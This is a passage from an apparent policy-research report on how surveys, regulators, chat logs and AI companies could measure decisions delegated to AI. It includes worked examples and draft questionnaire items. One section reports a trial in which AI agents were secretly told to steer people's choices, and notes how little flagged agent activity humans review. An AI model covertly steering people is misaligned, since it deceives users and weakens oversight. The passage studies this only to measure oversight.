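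Two other results are relevant to where surveys should ask about decisions handed to AI. Employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, while the business itself used AI in a function in 18%. Some employees therefore use it without any formal adoption, and the manager who fills in the form may not know how. Firms that used AI in more functions, and invested more in the changes it required, were also more likely to report job losses. Once the analysis accounted for those two factors, employees' use of AI for tasks had no significant link to job losses. This correlation does not show that AI caused the losses, but it suggests that the AI a business builds into its functions matters more for its staff than employees' use of chatbots. Built-in systems are also where a decision can most easily take effect without anyone approving it.

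By 2026, enough firms also used AI for the survey to ask about decisions handed to it. If respondents used AI at the same rate as firms in general, about 21,000 of the 117,000 did so. If one in 20 of those users let AI make decisions that took effect without approval, more than 1,000 firms would have said yes, which is enough for a national estimate but too few for reliable figures by state or detailed industry. Rarity is therefore no longer a good reason to leave out such a question, as it was in 2018.

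### The September 2026 proposal

On 9 September 2026 the Bureau published its next plans in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and opened a 30-day period for public comments. The notice is number 2026-18304 (Census State Data Centers, 2026).

According to Learn Laws, the Bureau wanted to repeat the AI supplement with small adjustments and add the three AI questions mentioned earlier to the core form. The question about how AI affects new employees is new, and the other two come from the supplement. Only businesses that report using AI would be asked these three questions, so the form would take no longer for the rest.

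The new question fills a gap. A company that stops hiring junior staff because AI can do their work may take years to shrink, since it can leave posts empty as people retire. Meanwhile, its total employment might look steady in every two-week round. But all three questions are about use and jobs. If the Bureau adopts them, it will be able to track from one round to the next whether AI is displacing workers, but not whether AI is taking over their decisions.

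The same proposal shows that the Bureau will take on a concept that is hard to measure. It includes a new core question about how uncertain firms are about their own future. The Bureau had measured this in its survey of management practices, but that method does not work in the BTOS, where firms describe their expectations in words such as "increased" or "no change". Its researchers first tried to infer uncertainty from how widely the answers were spread. They found this unconvincing, so they wrote a direct question and tested it in interviews. In August 2026 they published what had worked and what had not.

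The Bureau could develop a question about delegation in the same way, starting with the indirect evidence on tasks and functions and asking directly if that evidence proves too weak. It was better placed to measure uncertainty, because it already had a method to adapt and knew why it wanted the figure. According to Learn Laws, the Bureau is considering other AI topics for later versions of the survey and may publish supplement results more than once a year.

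## The case for measuring delegation outside statistical agencies

In 2024, two British financial regulators asked firms how far their AI systems make decisions without a person, a question the US Census Bureau does not ask. Their survey supports the view that organisations with inside access can best measure delegation. Regulators can question the firms they supervise, researchers can read what people type to chatbots, and AI companies can see what their own agents do. A statistical agency has only a short form and relies on what the person filling it in knows.

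### The 2024 survey of British finance

The Bank of England supervises British banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how financial firms treat customers and markets. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the results of their third joint survey. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% already used AI. The respondents included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks.

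The regulators counted AI use cases, meaning separate applications such as a model that screens card payments for fraud. Firms reported a median of nine, but the median was 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international ones. Of all use cases, 55% involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous.

Other writers have relied heavily on the 2% figure. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) cites it as a sign that financial firms automate pieces of work faster than they hand over final responsibility. But the figure understates delegated decision authority because it leaves out systems that the regulators call semi-autonomous, which make a range of decisions on their own and involve people only in critical or ambiguous ones. Birch, the invented shoe shop, would have such a system if its software settled ordinary refund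 requests and passed unusual ones to the owner. The software's answers to ordinary requests would stand unless someone stepped in.

The Bank is unclear about how many use cases are semi-autonomous. It gives the 55% figure "with 24% of those being semi-autonomous", which could mean 24% of the 55% (about 13% of all use cases) or 24% of all use cases. Adding the fully autonomous ones gives about 15% or 26%, at least seven times the headline figure. The caption of the chart showing these results is also confusing because it refers to percentages of firms rather than use cases.

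A share of use cases is also different from a share of decisions. Suppose only one of a bank's 50 AI use cases, or 2%, is fully autonomous, and the other 49 draft reports and summarise calls. That one use case could still approve or block two million card payments a day without human review.

The regulators also asked firms to rate the materiality of their use cases, which depends on factors such as the number of customers affected and the importance to the firm's finances. Firms rated 16% of use cases as high, 22% as medium and 62% as low. The report gives autonomy and materiality separately, so the fully autonomous 2% could be trading systems or spam filters. If firms rated both for each use case, the regulators could combine the answers and come close to the figure on major decisions that Kulveit and colleagues want.

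### The 2026 edition

The regulators repeated the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal briefing, 196 firms responded and 86% used AI, but the detailed findings come from the 105 that answered the full survey. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy.

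The 2% in the 2024 edition is a share of use cases, while the 2% in the 2026 edition is a share of firms, and 2% of 105 firms is two firms. The 2024 figure also covered every kind of AI, most commonly gradient boosting (32% of use cases), a method that combines many small decision trees and is often used for scoring. A scoring model that blocks payments by itself could have counted as fully autonomous in 2024 without being an agent in 2026. Legal 500 warns that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, so the two surveys don't show a trend.

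The newer survey improved on the older one by asking about particular decisions. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. A compliance officer doesn't need to interpret "broad autonomy" to say whether an agent makes payments.

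The ten respondents with the most AI systems had 43% of all reported systems and 62% of the high-materiality ones. A regulator can make sure those ten respond.

### Why a regulator could ask

The regulators had advantages over a statistical agency because they already supervised the firms. They knew which firms to ask, and they had a continuing legal relationship with them. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, addressed to a parliamentary committee, describes the survey as biennial and as one part of the Bank's regular contact with the industry. JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* reports that AI is a supervisory priority for 2026 and that supervisors will raise it with firms directly. A supervisor who doubts a bank's answer can ask about it at the next meeting. The Census Bureau can use the answers it collects only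 for statistics, so a business that gives a careless one has little to fear.

Third, financial firms are more likely to have a list of their AI systems than a business such as a shoe shop, which probably has no list and has no one accountable for governing AI. Financial firms could report use cases by business area, and 84% of those using AI had someone in that role.

However, the legal relationship could distort the answers. Legal 500 reports that the FCA expects human oversight of AI and holds senior managers personally responsible for it. A bank therefore has a reason to describe a system as supervised even if its staff approve whatever the system proposes. Firms may also not know the answers. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it.

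A consultancy's survey produced a much higher figure than the regulators' 2%. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 41% of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government said their organisation lets AI agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents initiated financial transactions in 21% of organisations and signed and executed contracts in 19%. Both figures could be accurate. A company whose agent pays small invoices up to a fixed limit might count towards the 41% but would hardly say that the agent has broad autonomy. The answers may also differ because executives want to sound advanced to a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, while banks want to sound careful to a regulator.

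### What chat logs show

Chat logs avoid the problem of self-reporting, because researchers can read what people asked AI to do. In *From Information to Delegation* (2026), Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues at the consultancy Stripe Partners analysed 1.5 million messages that 6,304 people in the United States and India had sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. A data company had recruited the volunteers and paid them for their chat histories.

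The researchers split long chats into single-topic conversations and trained a model to pick out those about finance, which were 5.1% of the American conversations and 6.3% of the Indian ones. A second model labelled each with one or more of 12 purposes, and 11 of these belonged to one of three levels of decision authority:

- **Inform**: the user wants facts or explanations, such as this year's tax-free savings allowance.
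- **Shape**: the user wants analysis or advice, such as whether to refinance a mortgage.
- **Act**: the user wants the AI to carry something out, such as moving money to the best savings account.

In the United States, 63.5% of financial conversations were at the first level, 58.6% at the second and 0.3% at the third. In India the figures were 72.1%, 49.7% and 0.1%. Each country's figures add up to more than 100% because one conversation can have several purposes.

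The 1.5 million messages yielded about 28,000 conversations about finance, and only around 60 of those asked AI to act. Nearly all of the 60 gave specific instructions, mostly for budgeting and tracking. The top level also includes requests such as "Transfer £500 to John via PayPal", which leave the AI nothing to decide. Completing a transaction with some freedom to choose is the purpose closest to delegated decision authority, and it accounted for 0.0% of conversations in both countries.

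The model had few real examples of such requests to learn from, as another AI model wrote 96% of those used in its training. Its overall score was about 0.71 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missed labels, where 1 is perfect. Even if the model had missed half of the requests to act, the American share would be only 0.6%, so they were probably rare among these users.

The sample is young, with 89% of the Indian users aged 18 to 34, compared with 41% of Indian adults. Bilal and colleagues reply that people who use AI tend to be younger anyway. What the logs leave out matters more than who is in the sample:

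- A log ends before the decision. Someone who asks whether to refinance and then does whatever the chatbot suggests has given it real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but the log records only a request for advice.
- A person can ask only for what the product can do. If a chatbot has no access to a bank account, few users will ask it to move their savings, however willing they might be.
- The logs contain what consumers typed to two chatbots. A bank's loan model, which may refuse the same person a mortgage, doesn't appear in them, and neither does Birch's refund software.

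AI companies hold far larger collections of chats. Bilal and colleagues cite studies of ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot conversations, but say earlier work mostly describes what people use AI for rather than how much authority they give it.

### What AI companies report about themselves

AI developers have also published figures on how much of their own research AI does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects these figures. Anthropic uses a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, agents do large parts of a task while people direct them closely and make the decisions. At level 4, agents complete most of a task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve the output.

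More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 3 or above. The share at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and Anthropic reported no category of work at level 5. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

These figures show task automation advancing quickly, but they don't show delegated decision authority, since people still approve the output even at level 4. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that the rise to 26% means decisions such as safety assessments and deployment are increasingly being handed to AI. The figures support the more cautious account in the body of the report, which notes that people still set the main research directions and decide whether to launch or stop major projects.

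Approval may not mean much, though. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. People also review little of what agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

### A proposal for compulsory disclosure

Pistillo and colleagues want a federal centre for AI standards to decide what leading AI companies should report about decisions they hand to agents. The companies would report confidentially to the government, publish the information in the safety reports that California and New York require, or both. Independent examiners would check it. For research decisions, the companies would disclose:

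- the automation level of each type of research task, with a flag for any line of research in which AI leads every task;
- how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without approval;
- which decisions only people may make, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model;
- how often people reject flawed proposals that the company has planted to test them;
- any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people.

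The first item includes a flag because an average can hide large differences between projects. A company could report that AI leads a quarter of its research overall while AI leads every step of one project.

Planting wrong proposals would distinguish the two refund clerks from the earlier example, who overruled the software equally often. If their employers slipped in 100 obviously wrong recommendations, the clerk with time to understand 10% of her cases would catch about 10, and the one who understands 80% would catch about 80. American airports already test baggage screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray screens. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people are likely to be more alert when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate how many errors they normally catch. Even so, planting errors is a much better way to measure who really decides than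 asking a manager, and a survey agency cannot do it. This is the best argument for leaving the measurement to organisations with inside access.

The proposal has weaknesses too. A company could keep its list of reserved decisions short and then truthfully report no breaches. At present companies disclose what they choose, in their own way. OpenAI, for example, publishes agents' success rates on different types of research task but not automation levels. Outside checks have had problems too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment so far, at Anthropic. Most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on computing power for safety work was dropped partway through.

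### Have any statistical offices asked?

New Zealand's new Survey of Business Operations might cover decisions handed to AI. The government announced that about 20,000 businesses with six or more employees would answer questions on innovation, business practices and the uptake of AI. The minister responsible said the survey would measure AI use across a large and representative sample for the first time. The announcement doesn't mention decisions made by AI, but this is weak evidence that the survey leaves them out, because announcements rarely list every question and one on who decides could easily come under "business practices".

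The United Kingdom's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which is separate from the national statistical office, recently surveyed businesses on AI. The contents page of its *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) lists a passage on "Decision-making surrounding AI deployment". The passage is in the chapter on how firms adopt AI, so it probably covers who chose the software rather than what the software decides.

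Some statistical office may have asked about delegated decisions. Ruling that out would require checking every questionnaire from Statistics Canada, the UK's Office for National Statistics and their counterparts elsewhere, including questions asked only once. The British regulators' survey shows that a public body can ask firms how autonomous their AI is and publish the results. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has also surveyed managers about software that helps to run their workplaces.

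### How the sources compare

The table compares these sources with the Census Bureau's two-weekly survey, which has the broadest coverage but no question on delegation.

| Source | Coverage | Independence | Comparability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA surveys | 118 UK financial firms in 2024, 196 in 2026 | Regulators ask, but firms rate themselves | Units and respondents changed between editions | Anonymised totals |
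| EY | 1,754 leaders in business and government | A consultancy asks, and leaders rate their own organisations | First edition | Published totals |
| Bilal and colleagues | 6,304 paid volunteers in two countries | Researchers classify the chats | Others could repeat the method on newer chats | Totals only, to protect users |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures | The companies' own research | Companies rate themselves | Each uses its own measures | Whatever the company publishes |
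| Disclosure proposed by Pistillo and colleagues | Leading AI companies | Outside examiners would check | One standard for all | Government, and possibly the public |
| Census Bureau's two-weekly survey | A sample of 1.2 million US businesses | A statistical agency asks, but firms report on themselves | Main AI question changed in November 2025 | Regular published results |

The biggest gap is in coverage. Birch isn't a financial firm or an AI developer, and its refund system leaves no consumer chat history. A consultancy's survey could include it, but only if the consultancy asked small shops. Figures from finance don't represent the rest of the economy, since banks have used scoring models for decades and answer to regulators who expect human oversight. Most businesses have no regulator asking how they use AI.

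Statistical agencies are also more independent, because they don't punish firms for their answers or sell them advice. But they cannot inspect a company's systems or plant errors to test its staff. They could copy the most practical feature of the 2026 finance survey by asking about particular decisions. Birch's owner knows whether his software can refuse a refund without asking him, even if he doesn't know whether it has "broad autonomy".

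## Whether a delegated decision can be defined and counted

A statistician who wants one figure for thousands of firms needs more than a yes or no from Birch's owner. She has to define a decision and choose whether to count decisions, types of decision, business functions or firms. She also has to set how much human checking means a decision no longer counts as delegated, and whether a refund should count as much as a million-euro contract. Statisticians routinely make such choices, but they matter unusually much here because the same firm's delegated share can be 2.5% or 90% depending on them.

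### What counts as one decision

A workable definition of a decision is a choice that commits the organisation's money or determines what a particular person or firm gets from it. Under this definition, refusing a refund and rejecting a job applicant are decisions, but wording the rejection letter is not.

It is hard to say where one decision ends and the next begins. Suppose a customer returns three pairs of shoes in one parcel and a shop's software accepts two of them. That is one decision if the unit is the request and three if the unit is the pair. The shop could report whichever unit its software logs, but a rival's software may log the other, and a total for both shops would then mix the two units.

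Bilal and colleagues met the same problem in their chat logs, because people often raise several unrelated topics in one session. They left sessions of up to ten messages whole and split longer ones wherever two consecutive messages shared no uncommon words, but kept each very short message with the one before it. This produced about 292,000 American conversations and 213,000 Indian ones, and a different rule would have given different totals. The choice of unit also affected their main result, since counting users instead of conversations raises the American share of requests for AI to act from 0.3% to 0.8%.

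Fixed rules also make delegated decisions hard to count. If Birch's owner tells the software to refuse all returns after 30 days, he has arguably made one decision himself, which the software carries out thousands of times. If he lets a model judge from photographs whether a shoe has been worn, nobody has decided the case in advance. A sensible convention would credit AI with a decision only when the answer depended on the software's judgement rather than on a rule set by a person.

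### Where human review ends delegation

Engineers have been grading the division of work between people and computers for almost half a century. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation that became the best-known scale of this kind. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reproduces all ten. The table restates them in plainer words and applies each to a refund desk.

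| Level | What the computer does | At a refund desk | Does its answer stand unless a person steps in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk decides alone | No |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Lists refund, voucher, repair and refusal | No |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Leaves refund and voucher | No |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Suggests a refund | No |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Pays once the clerk clicks "approve" | No |
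| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts | Pays at 5 pm unless the clerk objects | Yes |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | Pays and sends the clerk a list | Yes |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | Pays and keeps a log | Yes |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if it decides to | Pays and reports the cases it selects | Yes |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | Pays, and the clerk cannot intervene | Yes, and nobody can step in |

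Delegated decision authority begins between levels 5 and 6. Other scales have fewer levels but a similar dividing line. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) has five levels, from 0 to 4. At level 2, a person approves or changes the system's choice before it runs. At level 3, the system runs by itself, though a person may intervene at any time. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has four levels. It classifies an automated lending decision as "human-on-the-loop" if people can override it afterwards and "human-out-of-the-loop" if they cannot. Both are delegated, because the borrower gets the software's answer either way.

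A survey probably doesn't need to offer all ten levels as answers. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers software that helps people explore data in charts, found only five of them in use. One system it reviewed worked at more than one level, since one module offered a single suggestion while the rest offered more. A single answer for a firm, or even for one piece of software, can therefore be wrong for part of what it does.

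Some cases are hard to place even with the full scale. At level 6, suppose 1,000 refunds are due for payment at 5 pm and the clerk reviews only 300 in time. The other 700 get no human review, though the software treated all of them alike. Level 3 can also include delegated decisions, even though a person makes the final choice. If hiring software picks ten applicants out of 200 and a manager appoints one of the ten, 190 people are rejected without anyone reading their applications. Whether the software "narrowed the options" or made 190 decisions depends on whether the statistician counts jobs or applicants.

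Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000 by splitting automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This helps with counting because only choosing an action involves authority. Payroll software that transfers the salaries a manager has set is highly automated at the last stage but makes no decisions. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation by the work it takes over from people. This definition is less useful because it excludes Birch's software if the shop never had a clerk.

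Shneiderman's more basic objection is that a single scale from human control to computer control implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He thinks good design can provide a lot of both. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make more precise cuts than she could by hand. Similarly, two shops might both use software to settle every refund request. In one, the owner sets the spending limits, sees each refusal the same day and can reverse it with a click. In the other, the owner can only switch the system off. Both have delegated 100% of their refund decisions, but the first owner has kept far more control. Any measure of the share of decisions delegated therefore has to include some information about whether people can reverse the results. Shneiderman also quotes Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

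### One firm, several delegated shares

Cedar is a third invented company, a European wholesaler of office supplies. In one year it makes 10,000 refund decisions at €20 each, 200 credit decisions for business customers at €10,000 each, and 5 supplier contract decisions at €1 million each. AI settles 9,000 of the refunds on its own. It also recommends a decision on each of the 200 credit cases, and staff accept 196 of the recommendations unchanged. People choose the suppliers without AI.

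Cedar makes 10,000 + 200 + 5 = 10,205 decisions. The money involved is €200,000 in refunds, €2 million in credit and €5 million in contracts, or €7.2 million altogether. If only the refunds that AI settles alone count as delegated, the shares are

- by count, 9,000 ÷ 10,205 = 88%;
- by value, €180,000 ÷ €7,200,000 = 2.5%.

If the accepted credit recommendations count too, AI gains 196 decisions worth €1.96 million, and the shares become

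- by count, 9,196 ÷ 10,205 = 90%;
- by value, €2,140,000 ÷ €7,200,000 = 30%.

The next table adds three other units. Cedar's refunds, credit and contracts belong to three of the Census Bureau's 15 business functions.

| Unit | AI settles alone | Accepted recommendations included | What the statistician has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 88% | 90% | A €20 refund matters as much as a €1 million contract |
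| Euro | 2.5% | 30% | A decision matters in proportion to the sum involved |
| Type of decision, by who settles most cases | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | The three types matter equally, and no important type is missing |
| Business function | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 | One type of decision can stand for a whole function |
| Firm | Yes | Yes | One delegated decision is enough |

Including the accepted recommendations hardly changes the share by count, because Cedar makes so few credit decisions, but it makes the share by value about twelve times as large. Someone who publishes a count could therefore be careless about human review and still get nearly the same figure, though that figure would reflect almost nothing except how Cedar handles refunds.

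Kulveit and colleagues wanted to know what fraction of *major* decisions AI makes. If a major decision is one worth at least €5,000, Cedar makes 205 of them, and AI's share is either 0% or 96% (196 of 205), depending on the review rule.

Neither extreme is likely to be right. A share of 0% is right only if staff judged every credit case themselves, and 96% only if they judged none of the cases in which they agreed with the software. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, AI has real authority over the cases that staff approve without being able to judge them. If staff can judge 160 of the 200 cases and approve the other 40 anyway, Cedar's delegated share by value is (€180,000 + €400,000) ÷ €7.2 million = 8%. If they can judge only 20, the share is 27.5%. The records would look the same in both cases, as they do for the two refund clerks.

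The value of a decision is also open to argument. Most of a loan is repaid, and if Cedar hadn't signed with one supplier, it would have bought similar paper from another. Suppose a bad credit decision costs Cedar €500 on average and a poor choice of supplier €30,000, while a wrong refund costs the full €20. The money that depends on the right decisions is then €200,000 + €100,000 + €150,000 = €450,000. The refunds that AI settles alone make up 40% of this, 16 times their share of the full sums. This measure is probably closer to what people mean by an important decision, but no firm's accounts contain it. Accounts also leave out refusals, since a refused loan never becomes a transaction.

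AI's share of decisions by value can change even if nobody hands decisions to AI or takes them back. If Cedar signed ten supplier contracts next year instead of five, the value share would fall from 2.5% to 1.5%. High-volume decisions, by contrast, dominate the share by count. A bank whose software approves two million card payments a day makes as many decisions in eight minutes as Cedar does in a year, so a national share by count would mostly measure card payments. The share by count also depends on how statisticians treat rules. If Cedar's managers had written a fixed refund rule that settled the 9,000 cases, and a statistician counted it as one human decision, AI's share would be 0 out of 1,206.

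None of this makes counting impossible. Payments can be counted even though different measures give different results. US Federal Reserve figures show that Americans make most of their non-cash payments by card but move most of the money by bank transfer. But payments have a clear unit and an exact value, and the banks involved record both. Most decisions have neither, so a single headline percentage would be misleading.

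### The decision automation rate

One index already includes a measure of this kind. In Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, the purpose is to tell investors and managers how far a company is from the best use it could make of AI. A company gets a score from 0 to 10 in six areas, and one of these is its "decision automation rate". Barr also provides a questionnaire for managers, with four questions on each area. The main one on decisions is about the fraction of "recurring operational and strategic decisions" that AI recommends or makes, and it has these answers:

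| Score | Share of recurring decisions | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing |
| 3 | Under 10% | Assists |
| 5 | 10–30% | Recommends, and a person must approve |
| 7 | 30–55% | Decides, and a person can override it |
| 9 | Over 55% | Decides, and people review only exceptions |

The idea is good because the answers separate recommending from deciding, which the Census Bureau's AI questions do not. Barr also requires evidence for the top two answers, such as a company filing or an internal dashboard, and caps the score at 5 without it.

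But each answer combines a share of decisions with a type of AI involvement, as if the two always rose together. No answer fits a hospital where AI recommends on 80% of decisions and doctors approve each one, or a firm that has fully automated a fifth of its decisions and kept AI out of the rest. Barr doesn't define a decision or say how to weight one, so Cedar's manager could truthfully choose the top answer based on the number of decisions (88%) or one near the bottom based on their value (2.5%).

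The cut-off points are also inconsistent. Barr's separate scoring guide for analysts requires AI to make recommendations on 20–40% of decisions for a score of 5, and full automation of more than 60% for a 9. A company that has fully automated 57% of its decisions would get a 9 based on its manager's answer but a lower score from an analyst.

The company's score for decisions is the average of four answers, and the other three concern how well it governs its models, how fast its AI decides and how many business areas are involved. For example, a bank where AI recommends on a quarter of decisions and staff approve each one would get 5 for the share. If it also has a board committee for model risk (9), scores payments for fraud in real time (5) and uses such systems in three areas (5), its average is 6. If refunds are most of Birch's recurring decisions and the owner can prove that his software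 settles them, Birch would get 9 for the share, 1 for having no governance, 5 for speed and 3 for its single area, an average of 4.5. The bank gets the higher "decision automation rate", although its staff approve every recommendation and Birch's software settles refunds without approval. This may suit an investor who wants to know whether a company uses AI competently, but it doesn't measure how much authority AI has.

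Barr reports a small internal trial in which the method was applied twice to the same seven companies and produced fairly similar rankings. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.68 for decisions and for AI revenue, compared with 0.82 for areas such as data infrastructure. Barr attributes the lower figure to how much analysts had to infer from the way executives talk to investors, and has not yet formally tested the method with independent teams.

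Barr's published company scores come from public sources. The parcel company UPS and the hospital chain HCA Healthcare both get 4.0 for decisions. The UPS score is based on its use of AI in routing, pricing and network planning. The HCA score is based on its use of AI for staffing and predicting sepsis, along with pricing that people still do by hand. This evidence shows that the companies use AI in areas that involve decisions, but not what share of the decisions AI makes. Barr acknowledges that companies rarely disclose how many of their decisions are fully automated, and estimates that public sources can settle only 40–55% of the scoring range in this area.

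### How unemployment and food insecurity became countable

Statisticians regularly publish figures for ideas vaguer than delegation, such as unemployment. American censuses up to 1930 recorded people's usual occupation, which showed little about who was out of work during the Depression. From 1940, government surveys asked what people had done in a particular week. People now count as unemployed in the United States if they had no paid work in the survey week, were available for it and had actively looked for a job in the previous four weeks. Workers awaiting recall from a temporary layoff also count. Anyone who did even one hour of paid work counts as employed. This threshold is arbitrary, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes five other measures beside the official rate. The broadest includes people who have given up looking and part-time workers who want full-time jobs.

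A statistician could treat delegation in the same way. The narrow measure would include only cases that AI settles alone, and the broad one would add recommendations that staff accept. Cedar's figures by value, 2.5% and 30%, would then appear side by side, and the difference would show how much the measure depends on whether its staff really check the credit cases.

The US Department of Agriculture measures food insecurity differently. It developed a list of up to 18 questions about events in the past year, such as whether adults had skipped meals because there wasn't enough money for food, instead of asking households whether they were "food insecure". A household that reports at least three of these conditions counts as food insecure. The conditions range from mild to severe, and households that report the severe ones usually report the milder ones too, which is some evidence that they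 all reflect one underlying problem.

Delegation might not fit on a single scale. A bank may let software refuse loans and still have people handle every complaint, while a shop does the reverse, so it's hard to say which has delegated more. A survey about food can put its questions to every household, but many firms never lend money or pay refunds. A list of decisions would therefore need a box for firms that don't make them, and each result would have to be a share of the firms that do. Adding the answers into one score would be premature until someone had shown that the items measure the same thing. It would be more useful to ask firms about specific events in a stated period, without asking about delegation in general.

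### Three draft questions

A firm can describe how it usually handles refunds without counting them, so questions about types of decision avoid most of the problems with Cedar's 10,205. In its survey of management practices, the Census Bureau already asks who makes certain decisions in a plant, though the choice is between people. The draft questions below are for businesses that have already said they use AI. The person filling in the form may not know the answers.

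**Who settles the cases.** "Between [date] and [date], how did this business settle most cases of each of the following?" The list would have five rows: refunds and complaints, credit for customers, prices for individual customers, payments to suppliers, and rejections of job applicants. The answers would be:

- an employee decided without AI;
- an employee decided after seeing an AI recommendation;
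- AI decided, and the result took effect before an employee approved it;
- other software decided, using fixed rules;
- there were no such cases.

Cedar would tick the AI box for refunds and the recommendation box for credit. The results would show, for instance, what share of the AI-using firms that grant credit leave most cases to AI, and repeated surveys would show whether that share was rising. They wouldn't show how many decisions or how much money this involves. They would also miss a firm whose AI settles 45% of its cases, and any type of decision that isn't on the list.

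**How much AI can commit.** A survey could ask, "What is the largest amount that AI could pay, refund or spend for this business without an employee's approval?" The possible answers would be nothing, under $100, $100 to $999, $1,000 to $9,999, $10,000 or more, and no limit. This question reflects the importance of decisions without having to weight them, and of the three it is the closest to the unsupervised spending that Kulveit and colleagues proposed to measure. If firms moved to higher bands over the years, AI would be gaining authority over larger sums, even if the AI use rate stayed flat. But the answers wouldn't show how often AI uses this authority. Cedar might answer "under $100" although its software settles €180,000 of refunds a year. A firm that lets AI reject job applicants but not spend money would answer "nothing".

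A survey could include the question "When an employee approved an AI recommendation, did the employee usually look at the details of the case first?" The possible answers would be "yes", "only if the software flagged the case", "no" and "no such approvals". The question is meant to separate staff who judge the cases from staff who approve whatever appears on the screen, which Cedar's 196 acceptances cannot do. The answers would give a rough idea of how many firms belong in the broad measure but not the narrow one. They would not show whether the employee understood the details. A manager might describe the company's policy instead of what staff do, and a credit officer at Cedar who opened all 200 files without reading them could still count as a "yes".

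## Whether survey respondents can report who decides

The three draft questions rely on the respondent knowing how the business settles its cases. That is a safe assumption at Birch, where the owner installed the refund software himself, but not at an insurance company with 20,000 employees. The insurer's claims software may pay small claims, its recruitment software may reject applicants, and an advertising platform may choose how much to bid for each ad. The statistical agency's form may go to someone in the accounts department, who answers for all three systems.

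### How one person answers for a business

Survey methodologists usually divide answering a question into four steps: understanding it, recalling the facts, judging what the facts add up to, and reporting an answer. A mistake at any step can make the answer wrong. Suppose the finance manager at Cedar, the office-supplies wholesaler, receives the draft question about how the business settled most of its refund and credit cases.

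| Step | What she has to do | How she could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | See that "AI decided" means the result took effect before an employee approved it | She takes it to mean that AI was involved, and ticks it for credit as well |
| Recall | Know how the refund desk worked between the two dates | She remembers how it worked before the software arrived |
| Judgement | Work out who settled most of the refunds | She thinks of the awkward cases that reach her desk, which people settle |
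| Reporting | Tick the box that fits | She ticks "an employee decided" because it sounds more responsible |

Recall is harder in a business than in a household because the facts are spread over several people and computer systems. Cedar's respondent can look up total refunds in its accounts, but only the refund software's log, if it keeps one, shows whether a person approved each refund. She could phone the refund desk, but because the survey is voluntary and accepts estimates, she will probably guess.

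Delegation causes the most trouble at the judgement step. The overloaded refund clerk and her manager both believe the clerk decides, so either would honestly report that an employee decided after seeing a recommendation.

### What executives, workers and office staff report about AI

Surveys of AI use already produce very different figures depending on whom researchers ask. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared three American surveys from the end of 2025.

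| Survey | Who answers | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | One respondent per business | Share of firms using AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Share of the workforce using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Share of the workforce at firms using AI | 78% |

Allen thinks most of the spread probably comes from what each survey counts. The executives' figure weights each firm by its number of employees, and large firms use AI most. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56.2% of the jobs.

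However, weighting closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the BTOS and the executives' survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* showed that it raises the BTOS rate only to 32%. Much of the remaining 46-point gap must come from differences in the questions, in who answered them, or in which firms chose to respond.

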